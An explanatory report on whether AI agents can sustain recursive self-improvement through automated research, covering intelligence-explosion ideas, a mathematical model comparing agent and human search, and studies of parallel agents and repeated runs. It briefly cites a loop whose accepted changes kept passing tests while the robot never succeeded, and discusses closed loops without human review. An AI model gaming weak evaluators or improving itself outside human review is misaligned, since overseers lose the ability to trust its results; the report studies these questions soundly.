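# Whether AI agents can sustain recursive self-improvement through automated research

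## What does it mean for AI to improve itself through research?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

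The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, and thought the most likely outcome was a very fast rise to superintelligence.

Good's argument does not rule out that a machine may design one only slightly better than itself, and that the next improvement may be even smaller. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as the open problem, asking whether a system that uses its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent will keep getting returns. It uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms, and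 the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In Chicago the number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky calls the below-one case in AI an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy improvements run out quickly, each further gain takes far more work than the last, and even millions of machines as able as a great scientist achieve only a little more than one would.

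### The loop as it works today

Good's story begins with a machine that already surpasses every human, while the present version begins with less capable systems called agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computer for running experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it only answers a question once. The code around the model, which manages its prompts, memory, tools and search, is called the harness or, in some papers, the scaffold.

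A research agent works in a short cycle. It proposes a change to some part of an AI system, such as a new setting in the training code, and runs an experiment to test it. An evaluator, which can be a test, a proof checker or a human judge, then scores the result to decide whether the change is an improvement. The agent keeps the change if the score went up and otherwise drops it and tries another. The changes it keeps go into the next model or its harness, and the improved agents start the cycle again. Each step from one set of agents to the better set they help build is called a generation.

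Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a miniature version called AutoResearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether its prediction error fell, and keeps or discards the edit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts Karpathy's work among the minor early examples of AI doing part of AI research. Good expected that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but an agent can try many edits and keep the ones that score well without a theory of either.

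Self-improvement through research needs a good evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most trustworthy, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and they observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is strongest. With a poor evaluator, an agent can complete many rounds without making progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a robotics study in which the changes the loop accepted kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at its task.

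People disagree about how much of the cycle must run without humans to count as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines it broadly, covering everything from humans doing nearly all the work to humans doing none, and including loops whose gains soon fizzle out. This report uses the same broad definition.

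The survey by Chen and colleagues sorts self-improving systems by who checks the changes. In "human in the loop" systems, a person reviews each change. In "human on the loop" systems, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. "Closed loop" systems generate, check and apply their own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey fall into the "human on the loop" group. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude was leading 26% of model research and development by September 2026, with humans still supervising that work.

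An agent in a closed loop might check and apply its own changes for a week and then find no more improvements. The term "sustained loop" is useful for the stronger case, in which recursive self-improvement continues without human research effort.

### The parts open to improvement

An agent could work on several parts of an AI system, and experiments on some parts take much longer to produce results than experiments on others. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later training shapes its behaviour with examples and rewards. Both stages depend on the choice of data and on the low-level code that carries out the calculations on the chips. The harness, which is the software built around the model, needs no training.

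| Part | What an agent might change | How the agent learns whether the change works |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's structure, or the rule that adjusts it during training | It trains a new model: months at full size, minutes for a tiny stand-in |
| Later training | The practice tasks, or the rewards for completing them | It trains an existing model further and tests it, which avoids repeating pretraining |
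| Data | Which texts, or which examples written by other models, go into training | It trains on the new data and compares, so the wait depends on the training stage |
| Low-level code | The routine that multiplies large tables of numbers | It times the routine and checks the output, with no training |
| Harness | Prompts, memory, tools or search method | It runs the same model on test tasks: seconds for a redesign, plus the time the tasks take |

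*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that an improvement loop takes months for pretraining and seconds for a harness, but far longer for some parts of the wider supply chain. For example, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. It also argues that the fastest loops cover only a tiny fraction of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably stop producing gains quickly if everything else stayed fixed. Testing changes on small models can avoid the long waits, but a change that helps a small model does not always help a large one, and somebody eventually has to pay for the full-size run.

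Researchers sum up much of this progress as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. One way to measure it is to track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), cites estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed result in image recognition fell about threefold a year, and that the rate for modern AI models is closer to sixfold. The report attributes most of the gain to many small changes, and comparatively little to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

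That is encouraging for the loop, because an agent that proposes and tests changes is suited to finding small ones with measurable effects. It is less encouraging if the breakthroughs made those small changes possible. Counting up past gains cannot show whether the small changes depended on the breakthroughs.

The usual measure for agents is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long human experts take on each of a set of computer tasks, then gives the same tasks to an agent. Agents tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. The time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the agent's chance of success falls to a stated level, usually 50%. At that level, an agent with a four-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, though the agent itself may finish in ten minutes.

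A longer time horizon means people can hand over larger pieces of research, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can think of what to try next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the tasks used to measure time horizons are routine professional work on a computer, so even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on that kind of work. An agent with that reliability could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning as it works.

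### Four claims that sound alike

Reports that "AI is improving itself" can refer to any of four situations, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

The most familiar form of AI self-improvement is AI that speeds up human researchers. People choose the questions and judge the answers, and the model does part of the work in between. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that this has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

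Agents can also make discoveries on their own, starting from a stated problem and working without step-by-step direction. Genewein and colleagues list several cases, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and faster methods for multiplying matrices. Faster matrix multiplication can make the next model cheaper to train, because training consists largely of such multiplications, but the proof has no obvious use in the agents' next piece of AI research.

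A stronger claim is that agents improve the research process itself, meaning the procedure for finding improvements, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the "improver". They describe a direct check called the swap test, in which researchers start an earlier and a later improver from the same system, give both the same budget, and compare the resulting systems. A better final system is not enough evidence, because an unchanged improver can produce one by running for longer. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 26 claimed a better improver, but only 4 of those compared an earlier and a later improver under these conditions. Some of the other 22 may well be right, but their experiments cannot distinguish a better improver from a better starting point or a bigger budget.

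A sustained loop asks for more than any of these. The gains have to keep coming, generation after generation, with no human research effort.

The weaker claims can all be true of an agent that does not sustain recursive self-improvement. Suppose an agent works on its own harness while the model inside stays the same. Without human help, it finds a better way to store notes on past experiments, which makes it 10% better at finding improvements. The agent has made a discovery and improved the research process, and its users get more done. With its new harness it finds a second change worth 5%, then a third worth 2.5%, and so on, each gain half the size of the one before. However long it continues, it never becomes more than about 21% better at finding improvements than it was at the start.

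The halving is an assumption, and real gains could shrink faster or slower. Still, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly judges that an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness without changing its model might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off. For the loop to continue, the model has to improve too, and the new model has to find changes that the old one could not.

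Fast progress does not prove that an AI system's improvements build on one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model to show that more computing power or human effort can produce rapid gains even when they do not. A loop in which improvements do build on one another may also run too slowly at first to be distinguished from ordinary progress. Burtsev adds that such a loop can later die down as research gets harder.

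When AI agents do AI research, they use up the improvements they can find, but some of those improvements also let them find others. Cunningham and Shetty's 2026 apple-picking model represents the first process as picking fruit from a tree when only the lower fruit is within reach. Whether the loop lasts depends on whether agents extend their reach faster than they use up the improvements within it.

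## How do agents and humans differ as searchers for improvements?

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), agents search for improvements much faster than humans but can find only some of them, while humans can find them all. The model compares the two to a robot and a person picking apples from the same tree. Each apple stands for one improvement to an algorithm or an AI system, and its height stands for how hard it is for an agent to find. The robot costs less to run but cannot reach the upper branches.

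An improvement can be easy to make even if people keep missing it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Station, an AI research system, helped set one of the contest's records by finding a bug that made the training code ignore one of its settings. According to METR (2026), human contributors had missed the bug for months.

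In the simplest, static version of the model, the agents' reach never changes. Cunningham and Shetty also have a version that starts from the same picture of the search but lets agents reach higher as they pick.

### The equation

Count all the improvements that anyone could find as 1. Agents can reach a share λ of them, and only humans can reach the rest, 1−λ. If a company spends x_H on human researchers and x_A on agents, then

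improvements remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The search rates r_H and r_A are how quickly humans and agents, respectively, find the improvements within their reach, per unit of spending. The term beginning with λ represents the remaining improvements that both humans and agents can find, so spending on either shrinks it. The term beginning with (1−λ) represents the remaining improvements that agents cannot find at any level of spending, so agent spending does not appear in it.

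The expression e^(−r·x), where e is about 2.718, describes a stock that shrinks by the same fraction with each unit of spending. This follows from assuming that a searcher is equally likely to find any improvement still within its reach, regardless of what people or agents have already found. As the stock shrinks, the same effort yields fewer improvements.

Improvements may also cluster at certain heights. The general form of the model replaces λ with F(λ), the share of improvements at or below height λ. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that improvements to pretraining, where experiments are slow and expensive, are concentrated at greater heights, and that more of the improvements to prompts and harnesses are low. They present these guesses as rough sketches.

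Suppose, for illustration, that agents can reach 60% of all improvements (λ = 0.6) and search ten times as fast as humans for the same money (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). With one unit of spending, agents find 63% of the improvements they can reach, while humans find about 10% of all improvements.

| Total spending | Remaining, agents only | Remaining, humans only | Remaining, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
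| 1 | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| 2.6 | 44% | 77% | 44% |
| 5 | 40% | 61% | 35% |
| 9.2 | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

### Agents lead early and then get stuck

Agents start far ahead, but on their own they never get below 40%, because they can't reach the other improvements. Humans have no such floor and overtake the agents at about 9.2 units of spending. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to the tortoise and the hare.

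When humans overtake the agents depends much more on the share of improvements the agents can find than on how fast they search. If the agents searched a hundred times as fast, humans would still overtake them at about 9.2 units, because the agents would only run out of improvements they can find sooner. If the agents could find 80% of the improvements instead of 60%, humans would overtake them at about 16 units.

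In a review of ways to measure agents (METR, 2026), Cunningham calls the crossing point the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. The measure stops working if agents beat humans at every budget, as they would in the model if they searched faster and could reach the whole tree. In that case, Cunningham suggests comparing how much agents and humans must each spend to reach the same score.

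The review cites two studies on whether newer models gain more in reach or in speed. McFadyen and colleagues (2026) found that the gains between generations came mainly from greater reach and reliability, and less from doing the same work more efficiently. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) studied cyberattack tasks and thought that newer models had probably improved in both ways.

The ceiling also explains why running an agent twice does not double the gain. In the example, the first agent run, with 2.6 units spent, removes 56 percentage points of the original stock. A second identical run removes only 4, because the first took nearly everything within the agent's reach. Returns to human effort fall much more slowly. The first 2.6 units spent on humans remove 23 points, and the next 2.6 remove 18. So if one agent run can do a week of a researcher's work on some problem, two runs are worth less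 than two weeks of that work.

### When to stop paying for agents

To get the most from a budget, a company should compare what the next unit of money would buy. The rates at which agents and humans remove improvements are

agents: λ·r_A·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A)

humans: r_H × improvements remaining

At the start, agents are the better buy if λ·r_A is greater than r_H, and in the example it is 0.6 against 0.1. The return on agents then falls quickly as they use up the low improvements. The return on humans falls more slowly, because they can still pick high ones. The company should switch when the two returns are equal. Both contain the factor e^(−r_H·x_H), which cancels, leaving

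λ(r_A − r_H)·e^(−r_A·x_A) = (1−λ)·r_H

Solving for x_A gives the amount to spend on agents:

x_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A−r_H)/((1−λ)r_H)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A company should spend up to the amount this formula gives on agents, and anything beyond that on humans. In the example, the amount is ln(13.5), or about 2.6 units. At that point 44% of the improvements remain, and agents can reach only about a tenth of those.

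The switch comes long before the crossing point at 9.2 units. Between the two, a company that had spent only on agents would still have made more progress than one that had spent only on humans, but it would gain more by spending its next unit of money on humans. Comparing total progress can therefore make agents look like the better investment even after humans have become the better use of new money.

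Humans alone would need about 8.1 units to get down to 44%, so the agents save 5.5 units. Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues (METR, 2026), who apply these ideas to NanoGPT, call this the "cost saving". They think it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the crossing point does, but is harder to estimate. The two measures are nearly equal when agents get stuck almost at once. With agents a hundred times as fast as in the example, the cost saving would be about 9.1 units and the crossing point 9.2.

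A company may spend little on agents and still get a lot from them. With a budget of 20 units, the best plan spends only 13% on agents, but the same progress without them would cost 25.5 units. Cunningham (2026) therefore warns in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents' share of spending is a poor guide to their value. He argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than humans or not do it at all.

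Credit is also hard to divide between agents and humans, because humans could have found many of the improvements that agents found. Under the best plan for a budget of 10 units, agents and humans together find 79% of the improvements. Agents would have found 56% using only their share of the budget, and humans 52% using only theirs, which adds up to more than 100%.

### Human progress after the agents finish

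The equation can also take this form:

improvements remaining = e^(−r_H·x_H) × [λe^(−r_A·x_A) + (1−λ)]

Human spending appears only outside the brackets, so a given amount cuts the remaining stock by the same proportion no matter what agents have already done. In the example, humans need about 6.9 units of spending to halve what remains, both before and after an agent run. After the run, they find fewer improvements with the next unit, about 4 points instead of 10, because fewer remain.

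This differs greatly from the usual models of AI research, in which AI makes human researchers more productive or adds to their number. In those models, better AI permanently speeds up research. Here, each new generation of agents gives progress a one-time boost, and then the proportional rate returns to what humans can manage.

Cunningham and Shetty do not expect progress to look like a staircase in practice, because companies release models often and keep updating their harnesses, which would blur the steps. The model leaves out that people use AI in their own research and that human discoveries can give agents new things to find.

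### Why one number cannot describe the tree

Most models of research measure progress with a single number, such as the stock of ideas or the efficiency of an algorithm. The apple-picking model needs two numbers, one for the improvements remaining within the agents' reach and one for those above it.

Suppose two copies of the tree in the example each have 44% of their improvements left. Agents worked on the first and left 4 points of low improvements and 40 of high ones. Humans worked on the second, picking at all heights, and left 27 points of low improvements and 18 of high ones. Another agent run of 2.6 units would remove 4 points from the first tree but 25 from the second, whereas human researchers would make the same progress on either.

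So an agent's results depend on who worked on the problem before it. An agent will look weaker if it starts from code that other agents have already improved than if it starts from code that only humans have improved. Earlier human work also leaves fewer improvements for the agent to find, but it slows human progress by the same proportion, so the crossing point doesn't move.

Human work can also help an agent get a better final result. Agents starting on the untouched tree get stuck at 40%. If humans first spend 10 units, agents can bring the stock down to about 15%, because humans have already picked many of the high improvements. When an agent breaks a record on a heavily studied algorithm, much of its final score may therefore depend on earlier human discoveries that it could not have made itself.

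### Searching a bumpy landscape

Cunningham and Shetty describe the tree as a simplified version of a more general search problem. A researcher wants to minimize y = f(x), where x is a list of design choices, y is the resulting training time, and the function f is unknown in advance. Each possible design is like a place on a map, with its training time as the height of the ground. The researcher wants to find the deepest valley but knows the height only of places already tested.

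On a map like this, two designs with the same training time can have very different prospects for improvement. One may be on a slope, where small changes reduce training time further. The other may be at the bottom of a shallow valley, where every small change increases training time and the next improvement is far away. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at finding the best design near where they start and worse at finding distant valleys. The tree's two numbers roughly record this difference.

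They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who uses a similar picture for AI in mathematics, except that his aim is to climb a wall. He compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. These machines get over the lowest walls but are bad at partial progress, such as finding a ledge from which someone could climb further.

Modeling the landscape as a tree means assuming that it splits into many small landscapes, one for each apple, whose gains add up. Some real improvements do behave this way. In the AutoResearch experiment, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time to reach a set standard by about 11%.

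Other improvements work only in combination. One NanoGPT contributor told METR that they spent around two days adapting an idea from a published paper. It brought no benefit until they happened to adjust the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model. An agent that tests one change at a time and keeps only those that help would have dropped the idea. Such a pair of changes could count as one high apple, but then an apple's height depends partly on how the agent searches, and a better harness might bring it within reach.

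### How much agents could add in March 2026

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how far agents could advance a well-studied algorithm before getting stuck, both for March 2026. They estimate about one week of professional work in their introduction and around a month in a later passage. They do not explain the difference.

The two figures are best taken as a rough range, since neither comes from fitting the equation to data. For the week, they cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that an AI had made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress on one task. They call the month a "very loose reading of the evidence".

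METR's later test on NanoGPT found lower expenditure horizons, between $0 and $3,300 for six models. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. The result depends heavily on how much human work an improvement is assumed to take. Under METR's most generous assumption, the best model's horizon rises to $14,400, or 96 hours. The starting code already included some improvements that agents had found, which should shorten the horizon if the model behind these estimates is right.

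### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that finding one improvement does not affect the chance of finding another. Cunningham and Shetty concede that people can focus on promising places, but say it is unclear whether this would change the results much. Searchers who start with the easiest improvements will slow down sooner than the equation predicts, while those who learn from each improvement where to look next may keep up their pace for longer.

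The NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed said that their tools and intuitions got better with practice but good ideas became scarcer, and neither felt that finding improvements had become quicker overall. METR estimates that a 1% speedup kept taking about 16 hours of human work while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This fits the model's steady rate of human progress, though METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

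The equation also assumes, less visibly, that humans find high improvements as easily as low ones, since it uses the same r_H for both. If high improvements are harder for humans too, agents that clear the low ones leave humans with those that take longer to find. Suppose humans in the example search at a rate of 0.1 low on the tree but only 0.05 high on it. After an agent run of 2.6 units, their proportional rate of progress would be about 30% lower than before the run. An AI judge in METR's study estimated that original ideas took about eight times as much human effort per 1% speedup as ideas copied from elsewhere. Original ideas are not exactly the same as high improvements, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a single human rate.

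It is also uncertain whether agents find only shallow improvements. Humans have made some deep discoveries in the speedrun, such as Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model during training. Muon cut training time by 21%, and companies later used it in much larger models. When METR sorted the contest's first 77 records by originality, the four that credited AI systems were all shallow or moderate. But recent human records looked much the same, and four cases are too few to show that agents are worse at finding deep ideas.

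The assumption of a fixed reach may be the most important one. Cunningham and Shetty say agents stop finding improvements at some point and then need a stronger model or a better harness. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) offers one reason. A single question to a chatbot can show what an expert would think about a problem, and further questions add much less once the model reaches the edge of existing knowledge. That reason is weaker for newer models, because developers train them against checkable results and they can discover things no expert knew.

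The measured curves also show no clear ceiling. In the example, doubling the agents' spending from 2.6 to 5.2 units removes 4 points, and doubling it again removes only 0.3. But in METR's test, the newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Returns like these still diminish, since each equal gain costs twice as much as the last, but they do not reach a ceiling.

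Later agents kept improving for days. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), an agent cut training to 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. When Prime Intellect later compared newer models, the human record was 2,600 steps and the best agent had reached 2,726. About half of that agent's gain came after the first 24 hours. Humans were ahead again, as the model predicts, but the comparison does not cover spending, and an agent still improving after a day may not be near its limit.

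METR's NanoGPT paper says that the model "need not be taken literally". Humans will overtake agents if the returns on agents fall faster than the returns on humans, whether or not agents ever reach a ceiling. Cunningham prefers this weaker claim because researchers can test it without spending enormous sums on a single problem. The claim supports using agents first and humans later, but it does not imply that some improvements are permanently beyond agents.

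The model also leaves out human researchers who use AI. Cunningham and Shetty expect AI to matter more in the long run by replacing researchers than by helping them, but they are not sure which matters more now. Such help would change one of the model's main results. If AI doubled the human search rate in the example, halving the remaining stock would take 3.5 units instead of 6.9, and that faster pace would last.

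Finally, the model has a fixed stock of improvements, so human discoveries never give agents anything new to find. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real discoveries can open up new improvements. In late 2024, for example, a speedrun contributor borrowed from image processing a way of connecting a model's layers, and later record-setting runs built on it. If human work in the example added 10 points of new low improvements just after the switch, the next unit of money would again do more good if spent on agents. A company would then alternate between funding humans and agents, and the agents' total contribution would depend on how often humans gave them something new to work on.

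## Do more agents find more, or only the same things faster?

A company that can run one agent can usually run a thousand copies of it. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, identical copies search faster but don't find anything that a single copy couldn't eventually find.

Agents that differ from each other could find more improvements than identical agents. Suppose three agents can each reach 60% of all improvements. If they reach the same ones, together they still reach 60%. If their reach is independent, so that an improvement some agents miss is no harder than average for the rest, only 0.4³ = 6.4% of improvements escape all three, and together they reach about 94%.

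Real agents lie somewhere in between. Suppose every agent can find the easiest 50% of improvements, no agent can find the hardest 30%, and each agent can find a random half of the remaining 20%. Each agent still reaches 60% alone, but three together reach 67.5% and a thousand reach 70%, so agents beyond the first few add almost nothing but speed.

### What repeated runs add

Even copies of one model differ a little, because chance affects what a model writes. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 hard mathematics problems solved six each and eight between them.

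To work out what more runs would add, let p_i be the chance that one run solves problem i. The chance that k runs all fail is (1−p_i)^k, so

coverage after k runs = average over all problems of [1 − (1−p_i)^k]

The table applies this formula to an invented list with equal numbers of four kinds of problem.

| Runs | Easy (p = 50%) | Hard (p = 5%) | Very hard (p = 0.1%) | Out of reach (p = 0) | Whole list |
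|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 1% | 0% | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 10% | 0% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0% | 66% |

The first runs solve the easy problems, and later runs mostly solve the same ones again. Each tenfold increase in runs adds fewer newly solved problems than the one before, and coverage cannot exceed 75%.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one run, kept rising as the number of runs grew by several orders of magnitude. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains the shape of that rise by showing that if a list has enough problems that a single run almost never solves, the unsolved share falls only as a power of the number of runs. With an exponent of 0.3, for instance, each tenfold increase in runs roughly halves the unsolved share.

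Runs of one model overlap in what they solve mainly because the same problems are hard every time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found that attempts at the same problem are otherwise almost independent. It also points out that having a right answer among the attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. Without a reliable checker, a system might return its most common answer, and if that answer is wrong, more runs only make it look more certain. An agent that can test its ideas by experiment is better able to identify the right answer, provided the test measures the right thing.

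Scientific ideas can be especially hard to find by repeated sampling, because a good hypothesis may need two unlikely parts at once. If a model has a 1% chance of thinking of each part independently, only about one run in 10,000 will produce both. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) found that the gains from repeatedly sampling hypotheses levelled off even with large budgets, and offers a similar explanation.

### Where the curve flattens

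Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 difficult problems. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. If each run had had a 29% chance of solving each problem, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that the share solved would level off below 50%. It then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

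Adding other models helped less than one might expect. Together, all the runs Epoch AI had collected, from several developers, solved 57% of the problems. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14. ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, so adding a new tool may have increased the share of problems solved more than adding a different model did.

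A flattening curve does not prove that a ceiling exists. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of runs per problem cannot determine what coverage would be with more runs, even with infinitely many problems. Any forecast depends on an assumption about the problems the model almost never solves.

Newer models exceeded GPT-5's estimated limit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a revised version. A single newer model solved far more than all the 2025 models had solved together, although the revision makes the comparison inexact.

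Open research problems divide even more sharply into those a model can solve and those it can't. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved five of them. It made ten attempts in total at two of the five, and all succeeded. It made another ten in total at the other three, and four succeeded. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have covered about 13 problems instead of five.

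Larger budgets for each attempt may have mattered more than extra attempts. The standard budget was $300, and every solution to the three additional problems cost more than that, up to $1,384. Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up, so the larger budgets may not fully explain the additional solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, including a dozen that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in those attempts.

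For a self-improvement loop, it matters whether each new generation widens coverage or only becomes more reliable. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training against checkable answers can raise success on a single try while reducing coverage over many tries. If such training made the hard problems in the table easy but put the very hard ones out of reach, single-run success would rise from 14% to 25%, while coverage after 1,000 runs would fall from 66% to 50%.

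### Do agents have different ideas?

Research agents will duplicate each other's work if they think of the same things to try. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested this with 12 models from four companies. Each model gave ten answers for each of two tasks based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. Answers from different models were so similar that asking several models gave only a little more variety than asking one repeatedly.

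*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the ideas behind published papers with ideas that models produced when given a reconstruction of the research preceding those papers. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range and relied heavily on combining existing work. The human ideas came from many teams, so the study compares a model with a research community, which is harder to match than a single researcher.

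The difference may arise partly because each person knows a different part of a field, while every copy of a model has learned the same things. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) attributes this explanation to Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), who also blame models' tendency to fixate on an idea.

Training can reduce the narrowness. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model for originality, which raised its score for variety of research approaches from 0.74 to 0.94 out of 1. The study tested proposals, and a more varied set may not contain more that work.

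Agents working in parallel also repeat each other. *TIDE* (2026) studied agents searching for problems in workspaces and code repositories. Parallel agents that shared no information kept finding the same few obvious problems. Telling later agents to look for less obvious ones helped in one setting, but they still found less than a single agent. In the other setting, the instruction made results worse.

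Agents that share notes can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents in CORAL, a system with shared notes, that both built the same two features within 13 minutes. In the first case, neither agent could yet see the other's attempt. In the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have had to reread the right note to know. The paper's remedy is to have an adviser assign each agent different work. The instructions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) similarly keep agents independent at first and redirect those that converge.

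More variety does not guarantee better results. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared independent parallel attempts with searches in which each attempt builds on earlier ones. The parallel attempts were more varied, but some form of step-by-step search usually scored higher. Agents have to explore different directions and spend long enough on the promising ones.

### Karpathy's loop on 16 chips

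In Karpathy's original AutoResearch, one agent follows a single path, running one experiment at a time. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy wants a later version to resemble a research community rather than a single PhD student.

The team behind SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running computing jobs, gave one agent 16 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. With one GPU it would have run 80 to 96 in that time. It reached its best result in about eight hours, compared with 72 hours in a simulation with one GPU.

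SkyPilot's simulated one-GPU search eventually reached the same result as the search with more chips, so the comparison is evidence that extra chips made the agent faster, not that they let it find more. The SkyPilot team plausibly argues that the chips also changed what the agent could find. The agent tested six model widths at once and saw that a much wider model worked best. An agent testing one width at a time might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no gain and moved on. About three-quarters of the total gain came from the first 200 experiments, and the last 200 or so added almost nothing.

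### Letting the agent plan the search

Most AI discovery systems use a search rule that people wrote in advance. The rule picks some earlier attempts to show the model, the model proposes a new one, and an evaluator scores it. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, October 2026) lets the agent run the whole search. The agent looks up past ideas and results in a database, runs its own experiments, and decides which directions to pursue or abandon. When it stalls, it records what it has learned and stops, and a fresh agent continues with the same database but without the old chain of reasoning.

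In one test, several systems tried to make a program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated chip. All of them used Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator. With $25 of model spending, AgentDiscover got the program down to 1,016 steps, fewer than any of its four rivals achieved with $118. With $100 it reached 960, while the best rival reached 1,098. Its programs would also have come first in seven past programming contests.

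Most of these scores come from single runs, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated nine of the tasks, and AgentDiscover also had the best average on all nine. Better search therefore gets better results from the same model, although a competing system with a much larger budget might have matched AgentDiscover.

Starting fresh may explain part of the gain. After more than five attempts without progress, replacing the agent raised both the chance and the size of the next improvement. An agent's earlier reasoning apparently limits what it tries next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) similarly reports that an agent avoided risky ideas after failures.

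Farahbakhsh and colleagues also compared one agent with four agents sharing a database, using a smaller model on a scheduling task. The four agents found good solutions sooner, but five runs of each setup showed no clear difference at equal spending. This is direct evidence that extra agents can save time without lowering the cost of a result, though it covers only one task.

### Learning how to search from past searches

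AgentDiscover relies on the model's judgement to plan a search. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) instead tries to learn a good plan from experience. The system records each search as a tree in which every branch is a line of attempts. A short program, the search policy, decides which branches to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop.

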